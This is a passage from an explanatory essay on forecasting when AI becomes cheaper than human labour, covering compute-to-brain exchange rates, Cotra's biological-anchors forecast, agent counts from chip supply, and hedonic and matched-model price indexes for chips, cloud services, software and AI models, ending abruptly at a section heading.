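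Models that can now do some of that work need less computation than the brain estimate suggests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Even at a million tokens for an hour of work, that is at most 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second of the person's time, about a sixth of Carlsmith's figure. Dividing OpenAI's computing capacity by the brain estimate gives about 100,000 digital workers, while Epoch AI's token methods give 7 million. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, and at the trend of 49% a year, hardware would take more than 16 years to improve by the ratio between those two numbers.

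### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report that became the best-known AI forecast of its time. It estimated the computation needed to train a model rather than to run one. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She made six guesses at the computation this would take, which she called biological anchors. The lowest, about 10²⁸ operations, came from what a brain does between birth and age 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹, came from all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave most of the weight to guesses in between that combined the brain's speed with the way neural networks learn.

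Cotra then projected three trends from 2025:

- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a log rate of 0.28, and levels off after a million-fold fall
- better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, a log rate of 0.23 to 0.35
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country

Cotra estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, and gave 2050 as her median. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised these probabilities to 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

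Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares these inputs with later data. Cotra's forecast for the price of computation held up fairly well. Its rate of 0.28 is slower than Epoch AI's 0.40 for recent AI chips, but over five years the difference is less than a factor of two. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra assumed would improve by about 30% a year. The later estimate is 200%, or a tripling each year, and over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 65.

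Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation required to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, partly because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined benchmarks than on general abilities. Even the 16-month figure was too slow, since the true halving time was about eight months. Later research found that algorithms improve fastest on hard tasks, where simple improvements are still available, and that the image benchmark was an easy task.

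Cotra had said she researched this part of the model least. When the analyst John Crox put updated figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The uncertainty over anchors, which critics had attacked most, mattered much less.

### Counting the agents that chips could run

Forecasters can now measure how many working AI agents a chip supports, without any comparison to the brain. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI report that does this for the world's chip supply. The report starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It converts the memory into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiplies by the number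 of agents each chip can run at once.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates 30 to 170 million agents if they run on frontier models, the most capable ones. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. This conversion compares only hours, counting one agent as about four people because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40. The report's upper bound is 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion people.

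The upper bound assumes that the same chips run DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap Chinese model, instead of frontier models. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, those chips support 30 to 60 million agents, 32 to 63 times fewer. Switching from Fable 5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore increases the number of agents about as much as nine to ten years of hardware progress at the trend of 0.40.

Dividing the cost of a chip-hour by the number of agents a chip can serve gives the cost of an agent-hour. In an Artificial Analysis test that Wccftech reported, a GB300 served 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so at $2.80 per chip-hour an agent-hour costs about 5 cents. If Epoch AI's count is based on a similar number of agents per chip, a GB300 can run one or two agents on Claude Fable 5, at $1.50 to $3.10 an hour each.

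An hour of a cheap agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a person's, or even an expensive agent's. The test in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* measures serving capacity, and its result doesn't depend on whether the agents' work is useful.

Suppose a person costing $50 an hour takes ten minutes to check each attempt at a one-hour job. If the cheap agent succeeds one time in ten, a good result takes ten attempts on average and costs about $84, nearly all of it for checking. If the expensive agent succeeds eight times in ten, a good result costs about $13, even though its computing costs about 45 times as much per hour. The 1.9 billion figure is therefore a good estimate of how many agents could run, but not of how much human work they could replace.

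Li and Bye also estimate that revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the chips served paying customers at current list prices. That range fits the 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, in which case an agent-hour sells for about $50. They caution that demand may not grow fast enough to use all this capacity. AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it followed its recent trend.

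The table applies each exchange rate to the same $2.80 chip-hour.

| Exchange rate | Human-equivalent hours per chip-hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | 500 | $0.006 |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 | $0.56 |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 0.05 | $56 |
| Thinking speed, short requests | about 670 | $0.004 |
| METR tasks, short requests | 20 to 200 | $0.01 to $0.14 |
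| METR tasks, long requests | 0.5 to 5 | $0.56 to $5.60 |
| One agent-hour, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.5 | $0.05 |
| One agent-hour, Claude Fable 5 | about 1 to 2 | $1.50 to $3.10 |

The METR rows are the best guide for a crossover forecast because they count the computation a model used on tasks that people had also done. They cover only software tasks and date from GPT-5.

### Software changes the exchange rate

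A forecaster who picks one of these rows and extrapolates chip prices from it assumes that the exchange rate between computation and human work will stay constant. That rate changes every year, usually faster than chip prices do.

Part of the change comes from the software that runs a model. *AI Value Capture*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the output per B300 chip running DeepSeek R1 with different software. Without any of three optimisations, each chip produces about 1,000 tokens a second. Spreading the model across many chips and processing prompts and answers on separate groups of chips raises that to about 8,000. Predicting several tokens at a time raises it to 14,000. This 14-fold gain equals more than six years of the hardware trend, with no change in the chip's price.

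Better models account for the rest. In the running example, if pay only keeps up with inflation, hardware progress alone leads to a crossover in 5.8 years. Adding the log rate of 1.10 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms shortens that to a year and a half.

The exchange rate can also move the other way, because agents that work longer and check their own results use more tokens per job. If tokens per job double every year while everything else stays on trend, the crossover in the example comes after 2.8 years. All three forecasts assume the same chips at the same prices.

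### What hardware prices are good for

Hardware series have some advantages over the faster-moving ones. They cover a longer period. Nordhaus's goes back to arithmetic by hand, while token prices go back only a few years. They also describe physical goods that analysts can count, such as chips sold and memory shipped. These counts are harder to inflate than benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by training a model for the benchmark without making it more useful. Chipmakers can make a chip look faster by quoting its speed in shorter number formats, as the last section showed, but the specifications give the format, so anyone can correct for it.

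Chipmakers also announce products a year or more ahead, so a forecaster can check a projection before its date arrives. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, extrapolated a 35% yearly improvement in chip efficiency and found that the result matched the reported performance of upcoming chips. Cotra's forecast also supports this method, because its hardware price was among the inputs that proved most accurate.

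A hardware trend is most useful to a crossover forecast for showing how much software has to contribute. For AI to go from ten times a person's cost to parity in two years, its cost has to fall at a log rate of 1.15 a year. Hardware contributes 0.40, which leaves 0.75 for software, so software has to cut the cost by slightly more than half every year. Gundlach and colleagues measured faster progress than that, so the forecast is plausible.

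If AI starts out a thousand times as expensive, the same two-year forecast requires software to cut costs about 21-fold a year. In *The plunging price of thought*, David Roodman and Luke Emberson estimate the fastest decline in any of these series, 13-fold a year for a fixed benchmark score, and that includes hardware improvements. Anyone who makes this forecast has to explain why software alone will cut costs faster than software and hardware together have in any of these series.

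## How official statistics hold quality constant

Performance per dollar is easy to calculate because chipmakers publish the speed of each chip. Government statisticians need a similar figure for every product that improves, but few products come with a single number for quality. Some price series for AI now use the methods that statisticians apply to computers and software.

Statisticians estimate how much an economy produces by dividing observed spending by a price index called a deflator. Suppose a chipmaker sells 10,000 chips a year at $300 each, and the second year's chips are 50% faster. Revenue is $3 million in both years. Measured output stays the same if the deflator is flat, but grows by 50%, matching the extra speed, if the deflator falls by a third.

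### Two chips at the same price

A matched-model index compares only products on sale in both periods, so that changes in quality aren't counted as changes in price. Suppose a chip with a speed of 100 costs $300. A year later it still costs $300, and a new chip with a speed of 150 sells for the same price. The index shows no change, because only the old chip was on sale in both years. But the best chip now costs $2 per unit of speed, down from $3, a fall of a third. The new chip joins the comparison the following year, but only changes in its own price affect the index, so the index never captures the increase in speed from 100 to 150.

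The matched-model method works if the seller reprices the old chip. Once $300 buys a speed of 150, a speed of 100 is worth about $200. If the seller cuts the old chip from $300 to $200, the matched-model index falls by a third, as it should. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, describe this as the law of one quality-adjusted price, under which competition makes the discount on the old version equal to the value of the new features.

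Sellers don't always cut the price of an old model when they launch a better one. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives an example. Intel launched its i5-6400 processor at $182 in 2015. In 2017 it launched the replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price but with a base clock speed of 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7. If Intel leaves the prices of existing chips alone, a strict matched-model index stays constant however good the new ones are.

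Products that disappear cause a further bias. Sellers tend to withdraw the models that have lost the most value, so the models left to compare are those that held their price best. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indices with an Application to PC's*, found that matched-model indexes for personal computers showed no price fall on average, while a quality-adjusted index fell steeply every year.

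### The time-dummy regression

The other standard method is a hedonic index, which uses a regression of prices on product characteristics to hold quality constant. The most common version is

ln(price of product i in period t) = a + b × ln(quality of product i) + d(t) + error

The coefficient b measures how much more a better product sells for. The term d(t) is the period effect, estimated with a "time dummy", a variable that equals 1 for prices from period t and 0 for the rest. In a monthly series, each month effect is the gap in log price between that month and the starting month for products of equal quality. If d is −0.41, a product of given quality costs e^(−0.41), or about 66%, of its price in the starting month.

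The regression fails with only the two chips above because they have different speeds but the same price in the second year, which makes the best-fitting b and d both zero. The method needs a range of products that shows what buyers pay for more speed. Suppose there is also a cheaper line, with a chip of speed 50 at $150 in the first year and another of speed 75 at $150 in the second, and the old chips stay on sale at their old prices. Fitting all six prices gives b = 0.81 and d = −0.17, a fall of 15%. Fitting only the four launch prices, two from each year, gives b = 1 and d = −0.41, a fall of a third.

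The 15% is lower because the old chips count as much as the new ones, even if hardly anyone still buys them. The same thing happens with real prices. Adams and Sawyer fitted the regression to Intel's processors for the third and fourth quarters of 2017, when 79 models stayed on the market, 13 left and 12 entered. The period effect was a fall of about 3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate term for new models showed that they cost 27% less than continuing ones with the same characteristics, but there were too few of them to move the overall estimate much.

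The simplest form of the regression also holds b fixed for the whole sample, although the value of extra speed may change over time. Researchers therefore often fit the regression to two neighboring periods at a time and chain the results together.

Converting back from logarithms needs a small correction because the exponential of an average logarithm is not the average price. According to *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) averages the exponentiated errors in each period, then multiplies e^d by the ratio of the second period's average to the first's.

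### Averages and spending weights

Matched-model and hedonic methods both produce many price changes that the statistician has to combine. Three formulas are common:

- **Jevons:** the geometric mean of the price ratios, with every product counting equally.
- **Törnqvist:** a geometric mean that weights each product by its average share of spending in the two periods.
- **Fisher:** the geometric mean of two indexes, one that prices the first period's basket of purchases and one that prices the second period's.

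Suppose one product takes 90% of spending and keeps its price, while another takes 10% and halves in price. If the shares stay the same, the Jevons index falls 29%, the Törnqvist 6.7% and the Fisher 7.1%. If the lower price attracts buyers and the second product's share rises from 10% to 30%, the Törnqvist index falls 13%. The Törnqvist and Fisher indexes, which both weight products by spending, usually agree closely, and whether to weight by spending at all matters much more. Researchers outside the industry often have list prices but no sales figures, so they have to weight products equally.

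Dividing total revenue by units sold gives an average price that doesn't hold quality constant. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) show in *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* that the average price of notebook computers rose because buyers shifted toward better models, so the increase wasn't inflation.

### Microprocessors

The Producer Price Index (PPI), which the BLS compiles from the prices that producers charge, tracked microprocessors with a matched-model method for years. The method worked while Intel, the dominant maker, kept cutting the prices of its old chips. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year. It did the same for about 60% of the chips it launched from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those it launched from 2010 to 2012.

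Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, compared the official index with their own hedonic indexes. They measured quality either by technical specifications, such as clock speed and number of cores, or by the chip's score on SPEC, an industry benchmark that times standard tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. They preferred the SPEC version, using only prices from a chip's first year on sale.

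| Average fall per year | Official index (PPI) | Hedonic, SPEC scores | Hedonic, specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 48% | 42% | 41% |
| 2004–2009 | 26% | 46% | 18% |
| 2009–2013 | 6% | 42% | 14% |

The three indexes roughly agree until 2004. From 2009 to 2013, the official index fell 22%, while the SPEC-based hedonic index fell 89%. If these rates applied to the example task, where AI starts at ten times a person's cost and pay rises 3% a year, AI would match the person's cost after 25 years on the official index and after four on the SPEC-based one.

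Byrne and colleagues closely reproduced the official figures with a matched-model index of Intel's list prices alone, so the slowdown came from the method and the sticky prices. The average launch price of a new chip still fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013 while performance rose, so the price at constant quality must have fallen even faster.

Outsiders can't tell why Intel stopped cutting its list prices. It may have given large customers growing discounts on older chips, which would make the list prices for those chips wrong. Or it may have charged the list prices, in which case buyers presumably moved to newer chips and few sales took place at the old prices. Using only first-year prices reduces the error in both cases, provided that discounts on new chips don't change over time. From 2009 to 2013, the SPEC-based index falls 42% a year with first-year prices and 27% a year with prices from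 each chip's whole life.

The average decline of 42% a year between 2009 and 2013 depends heavily on one step. Nearly half of the total decline, measured in logarithms, occurred from 2010 to 2011, and the other three steps averaged about 32% a year. Extrapolating the 42% would mean assuming that a drop like the one from 2010 to 2011 recurs every four years.

The 42% figure also overstates how fast the price of a unit of speed fell. From 2006 on, the coefficient on performance was between 2 and 3, so a chip that was 10% faster sold for 20% to 30% more. A hedonic index values an improvement at what the market charges for it. In the invented example, the coefficient b was 1, so the launch-price index and the price per unit of speed fell equally. With a coefficient above 1, the hedonic index falls faster than the price per unit of speed.

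The last column of the table shows how much the estimated price decline depends on the measure of quality. Around 2004, heat stopped Intel from raising clock speeds, so it put more cores on each chip and improved their design. SPEC scores kept rising, but the quality implied by the chips' specifications barely changed. As a result, the two hedonic columns use the same prices but give different rates of decline for 2009 to 2013, 42% with SPEC scores and 14% with specifications. Byrne and colleagues trust the scores because they are closer to the output of the user's work than specifications, which are an input.

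The BLS has since switched its PPI for microprocessors to a time-dummy regression, which, according to Adams and Sawyer, leaves out chips more than 15 months old. Adams and Sawyer also tested several hedonic formulas on simulated chip markets with frozen prices and found that the simple time-dummy version did best on small samples, although it may be biased. They add that there is no single true rate, because the result depends on the formula and the weights. Existing products keep their prices while better ones enter, which explains both the gap between Zhu's 7% and 40% for AI models and the gap in microprocessors.

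### Cloud computing

Renting a computer by the hour raises the same problem, because the provider can replace the machine it rents out at a given price. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel) uses the list prices of Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, from 2009 to 2016. For rented computing power, it regresses price on the processor power, memory and storage of each configuration.

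Quality-adjusted prices for computing fell 6.9% a year on average but did not change in most quarters. In the first quarter of 2014 they fell 28%, which is almost half of the total decline when measured in logarithms. Amazon had replaced most of its range with much better machines at roughly the old prices. A matched-model index would have missed the new machines' extra quality. The drop came just as Microsoft began to publish competing prices. From then to the end of 2016 the index fell about 5% a year, the same rate as before 2014.

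Matched-model indexes work well for products that don't improve, so the study used one for Amazon's storage service, where a terabyte in 2016 was much the same product as a terabyte in 2009. The index fell 17.3% a year, faster than the hedonic index for computing.

From 2009 to 2013, the price of rented computing fell 5.1% a year, while microprocessor prices fell 42% a year on the SPEC-based index. The comparison is rough because the chip study covers desktop processors and Amazon runs servers. Chips are also only part of what a cloud price covers, and a forecaster who assumed that cloud prices would fall as fast as chip prices would have greatly overestimated the decline.

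The cloud figures are based on Amazon's standard rates, which leave out discounts for customers who reserve capacity in advance. A customer moving to reserved capacity would have seen prices fall faster for a while. The study also had no sales figures, so a configuration that nobody rented counted as much as the most popular one.

In 2023 Sawyer and Claire O'Bryan tested time-dummy regressions for the official cloud index. Zhu describes the test as an exploration of a method the BLS might adopt. They used prices from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for 2017 to 2019. Amazon's prices showed a quality-adjusted change in only two of eight quarterly comparisons, a fall of about 3% and a rise of about 7%, both within the margin of error. Google changed neither products nor prices for almost two years. Even a good method yields little information when sellers change so little, and a few flat quarters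 are weak evidence that a price decline has ended.

### Software

The US consumer price index (CPI) uses matched models for software and makes no hedonic adjustment. Barbarino and colleagues find that the software index fell 5.3% a year for about 25 years, as sellers discounted old versions and stopped shipping discs. It then rose about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, an annual rate of 73%.

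Some of the rise comes from products other than software. The category includes flash drives and blank discs, and flash drives became 69% more expensive as data centers bought up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues attribute up to about a quarter of the category's increase to such items.

Software price indexes are harder to interpret now that sellers have moved from boxed versions to continuously updated subscriptions, which leave no old version to discount. Many sellers also include AI features in a fixed monthly fee and pay for the computing themselves. If customers use those features more and the seller raises the fee to cover the cost, the index records a price increase even though customers are getting more service. The Brookings article *Counting AI* describes another error. If a model becomes twice as useful and its recorded cost stays flat, official figures understate real output.

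Barbarino and colleagues tried a correction based on AI benchmarks. They found that scores improved by 39% on average between successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini over roughly the same four months, and assumed that only part of this gain reached ordinary software. With flash drives and discs removed, the category's annual rate drops from 73% to 22% if a quarter of the gain reached ordinary software, and to about 1% if half did.

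So the conclusion depends almost entirely on a share that nobody has measured. The 39% is also a weak basis for a price adjustment, since a model that improves from answering 50% of questions correctly to 70% has not become 40% more valuable to buyers. A regression would at least estimate the value of a higher score from what buyers pay. Barbarino and colleagues regard the benchmark gain as an upper bound on the improvement in consumer software.

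Agencies could adjust AI prices for quality the way they do for smartphones. When a new smartphone replaces an old one in the CPI, the BLS adjusts the old phone's price by the estimated value of the difference in quality. If an $800 phone is replaced by another $800 phone with features worth $100 more, the old price becomes $900 and the measured price falls 11%. No such adjustment exists yet for business spending on AI. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a paper from the agency that compiles US GDP, Highfill and Samuels (2026) say it is crucial to develop constant-quality deflators for that spending.

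### What a constant-quality index measures

An index of this kind is good for measuring real output, as in the chipmaker example at the start of this section, but it measures less about buyers than people often assume. Sherwood News' *Smartphones are 12% cheaper than last year* points out that phones fell 12% in the CPI while shoppers saw no such fall. Both can be true, because a shopper who wants a current phone pays the current price and gets a better phone.

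The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the theory in 1974. He described the relation between price and quality as a market outcome that depends on the tastes of all buyers and the costs of all sellers. The coefficient b is therefore neither what extra speed is worth to a particular buyer nor what it costs to make. Zhu notes that a hedonic index tracks changes in this price schedule, which does not measure anyone's benefit.

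Pakes showed that, under certain conditions, the hedonic index is still an upper bound on the change in the cost of living, so buyers gain at least as much as it implies. Suppose someone bought the chip of speed 100 for $300, and the index then falls by a third. They can now get the same speed for $200, and may find something they like better at that price. The cost of keeping them equally well off has therefore fallen by at least a third.

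The argument assumes the buyer can get speed 100 for $200, but no such chip is on sale in the example, so a buyer with no use for extra speed still pays $300. Mismeasuring quality can also make the fall in price look too large or too small. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* argues that conventional methods may overstate the fall when existing software can't exploit the new machines, and cites work by Benkard and Bajari showing that indexes can understate it when they omit characteristics that buyers value. The dispute is still open. Chicago Booth Review's *Is Inflation Being Understated?* (2026) reports research suggesting that the usual adjustments for quality and variety have understated inflation by up to 1%.

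### Why a wage forecast needs a different price

A deflator summarizes a whole market, but someone forecasting wage competition needs the cost of doing one job. Three employers buying from the same two chips would see three different changes in cost. The first needs a speed of 100 for its job and pays $300 in both years. The second has a large amount of arithmetic that many chips can share, and it pays a third less in the second year. The third needs a speed of 150 from a single chip, which was not available at any price in the first year and costs $300 in the second. The launch-price hedonic index falls by a third, which matches only the second employer's change in cost.

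A better AI model also lowers costs more on some tasks than on others. In the running example, where 40% of attempts succeed, a better model at the same price that succeeds 80% of the time halves the cost of a good result, from $500 to $250. On a task where the old model already succeeded 95% of the time, the same new model can cut the cost by at most 5%. A quality-adjusted index gives both tasks the same rate of decline because it values the improvement by the market price of a better model, which reflects all the uses buyers have for it.

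Spending weights cause a similar mismatch. They suit a deflator, which has to describe what the economy bought. If most of the money goes to the most capable models, a weighted index mainly tracks those models. But an employer with a routine task can use the cheapest model that does it well enough, and that model may account for only a small share of spending. A forecaster who wanted weights that fit this employer would base them on the wages the employer now pays for each kind of task.

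A hedonic rate is still the right input when forecasting work where the amount of AI a job needs shrinks in proportion to the rise in measured quality, as happened with speed in the arithmetic job. For a job with a fixed standard, the forecaster needs the price of the cheapest product that meets the standard at each date.

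## Quality-adjusted price indexes for AI models

The simplest way to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper is to follow the posted prices of models, but the result depends on which models the forecaster follows. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold fall, or a log rate of 1.37 a year. A forecaster who followed the most expensive model would instead have seen a rise, to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro.

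These prices come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which sorts 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fits a steady exponential decline to each.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Halving time | Log rate | Share of price variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 0.63 | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 0.45 | 31% |
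| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 0.19 | 3% |

The trends fit the data badly, and the flagship tier has hardly any trend. Du also defines the tiers partly by price, so a flagship model's successor leaves the flagship tier if it is cheap enough, and the models that remain are expensive by definition. Du does not seem to apply the price limits strictly, since the example of a mid-tier decline goes from GPT-4 at $30 to GPT-4.1 at $2, and the fitted mid-tier curve starts at about $61. The halving times therefore depend on a judgment about which models belong together.

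Reasoning models distort the raw price further. Du finds that they cost an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models over four quarters, but the quarterly ratio ranged from 0.5 to 83. The low came in early 2025, when DeepSeek launched its R1 model at $0.55. A single release can move the raw price that much even if the cost of a given level of ability doesn't change.

### Giving each model a capability score

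A quality-adjusted index needs a measure of how good each model is. Zhu starts from 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Most of the old prices come from web pages saved by the Internet Archive, including hidden data embedded in those pages.

Zhu then estimates a capability score for 782 models from 4,605 results on 64 benchmarks. No single benchmark would do, because none covers every model and the older ones have become too easy to separate recent models. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, Zhu fits

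ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here s is the share of questions the model got right, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fixes the scale by setting a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that scores 50% on GPQA Diamond then has a capability of about 0, one that scores 73% about 1, and one that scores 88% about 2. Going from 88% to 95% raises capability by about as much as going from 50% to 73%. A model's final θ is the value that best fits all its scores.

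Old and new models have few benchmarks in common, so Zhu uses ten shared benchmarks as anchors to link the generations. Each anchor needs at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and at least ten from later models, and it must still distinguish among the later models. Zhu fits the anchors first and then holds them fixed while estimating the other 54 benchmarks. This stops a new benchmark with a handful of scores from distorting the comparison between old and new models, but a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

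Only 500 models have both a price and a capability score. Zhu's main results cover the 496 that still have a score after Zhu leaves out six suspect benchmarks.

### The rolling regression

The index comes from the same kind of time-dummy regression that the BLS uses for microprocessors. The regression measures quality by θ, whose coefficient β shows how much more a more capable model sells for. Zhu fits the regression to 13 months of prices, keeps only the change between the last two month effects, then moves the window forward a month and repeats. Chaining the monthly changes gives the index. The window has to move because the market price of capability changes. A model one standard deviation more capable than another sold for about 2.2 times as much in the first window and about 1.6 times as much in the last.

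Each monthly change in the index splits into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which was worth 0.58 a year at market prices. The quality-adjusted index therefore fell by 0.51 a year (0.58 − 0.07), with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. A matched-model index of the same market fell by 0.07 a year.

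The 40% yearly fall therefore comes entirely from better models selling at roughly the old prices. An employer who moved from a typical 2025 model to a typical 2026 model did not pay less per token. The employer gained only if the better model needed fewer tokens or attempts, or if a cheap new model could do work that used to need an expensive one.

In the example task, AI starts at ten times a person's cost and pay rises 3% a year. The estimate of 0.51 gives a crossover in 4.3 years, and the ends of its interval give 16 and 2.5 years.

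### A fall in steps

Nearly two-thirds of the fall happened in three months, when new models entered the market.

| Month | Change in log index | New models that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |

Models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002 in any of these months, so a matched-model index misses nearly all of the change. The February step is the least certain of the three. Eight of the fifteen models that entered the data that month were older models that Zhu's sources had only just added, and removing the new releases shrinks the step by only 57%.

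The index fell by 0.81 between January and December 2025, a rate of 0.88 a year. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. The example task would reach its crossover in two and a half years at the 2025 rate. If the price fell no further, it would take 77 years, because only pay growth would close the gap. The intervals are too wide to prove that the decline has stopped, but they do not support extending the 2025 rate either. Zhu advises against using the fitted rate to forecast later months.

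The rate also depends on which other months are included. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers it to 0.43, because that leaves out the February step. An earlier version of the paper ran to August 2026 and reported 0.73. Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from the archive, so the set of listings changed almost completely. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Among the 203 models priced in both months, the median price change was zero. The apparent August price cut came from the switch in sources, and Zhu dropped the month.

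### Errors in the capability scores

A capability score is an estimate, and some models have far fewer benchmark results than others. Zhu tries three ways of handling the uncertainty:

- The main version, which Zhu chose before estimating anything, draws 20 plausible capability values for each model from the range its benchmark scores allow, computes the index for each draw and combines the results. This gives the 0.51.
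- Regression calibration pulls the less certain scores toward the average for models that entered the market at the same time. The index then falls 0.75 a year (0.43 to 1.07).
- Treating every score as exact gives 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19).

The main version gives the slowest price fall because its capability draws are made without using price data. The draws add random noise to capability, which weakens its estimated relationship with price. As a result, β is about 0.61 times what it would be with exact scores, and the index gives less weight to the same improvement in models. This makes 0.51 a cautious figure for forecasting, provided the benchmarks are sound.

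### Contaminated benchmarks

Benchmarks are unreliable if their questions leak into the text that developers use to train models. This leakage, called contamination, raises a model's score above what its ability warrants. It could make new models look better than they are and make quality-adjusted prices appear to fall faster than they did.

The natural test for contamination compares models from before and after a benchmark's publication, since only the later ones could have been trained on its questions. Zhu cannot run this test on seven of the ten anchors, because they are older than nearly every model in the data. The fallback test checks whether models from different years that are equally capable overall do equally well on the benchmark. Six of the nine anchors it can cover fail: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Contamination would produce this pattern, but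 so would other changes between years, such as developers putting more effort into one kind of question.

Zhu then removed the six and re-estimated the capability scale. The new scale ranks models almost identically (rank correlation 0.998), but the index falls much more slowly.

| Yearly log fall in price | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
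| Scores treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Changing the capability scale can cut the measured rate of price decline by more than half without changing the ranking of models, because the index depends on the distances between them. Suppose this year's market has a $1 model and a better one at $16, and next year's versions cost the same but are each one unit more capable. If the scale puts this year's models two units apart, each unit multiplies the price by four. Next year's $1 model is then as capable as a $4 model this year, so the price at constant quality falls by 75%. If the scale puts this year's models four units apart, all four models rank in the same order as before, but each unit only doubles the price, and the fall is 50%.

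The pattern was similar in Zhu's data. With scores treated as exact, removing the six benchmarks barely changed the capability gain over the period, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But it cut the price difference associated with one standard deviation of capability by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48 in logs.

The safest reading is that the data support a range of 0.34 to 0.89 and cannot narrow it, so 0.34 should not be treated as the true rate. In the main version, the change from 0.51 to 0.34 is within the margin of error, and two of the three intervals without the six benchmarks include zero. Removing those benchmarks also changes what "capability" means. The six cover general knowledge, common sense, science and school arithmetic, while the remaining four cover competition mathematics, machine-learning code and long software tasks, so the new scale may value models differently.

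The usual checks on a capability measure would not have revealed the problem, because they only compare how models rank. On those checks, Zhu's scale agrees closely with Epoch AI's own capability index and reasonably well with a public ranking of which models people prefer.

### Benchmark scores in official statistics

In a Brookings article, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose that US statistical agencies build experimental software price indexes that use AI benchmark scores or reliability measures to adjust for quality. They argue that current software deflators are too coarse and slow to capture improvements in quality.

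Zhu's audit shows that the choice of benchmarks could change such a deflator by a factor of two, and no one could tell from the rankings. Reliability has an advantage here because it is directly linked to cost, since doubling the success rate halves the computing bill for a finished job. A capability score has no such link, so an agency has to infer its value from what buyers pay.

One shortcut is to divide the token price by a capability score. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) do this in a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World*, for 19 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. They find that the token price fell 24.5% a year and that the price divided by Epoch AI's capability index fell 38.5% a year, close to Zhu's main estimate.

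The agreement is weak support for either figure, because the ratio of two scores depends on where the scale's zero is set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on Epoch AI's scale and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as 15% better. Adding 100 to every score would leave the differences between scores unchanged, but GPT-5 would then count as only 9% better. Zhu's regression does not have this problem, since moving the zero changes only the constant.

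The draft's figures are also not quite consistent. Its capability index grows 8 to 15 points a year, which is a log rate of 0.06 to 0.12 at a level of about 130, but its two price trends differ by 0.21.

### Weighting by use

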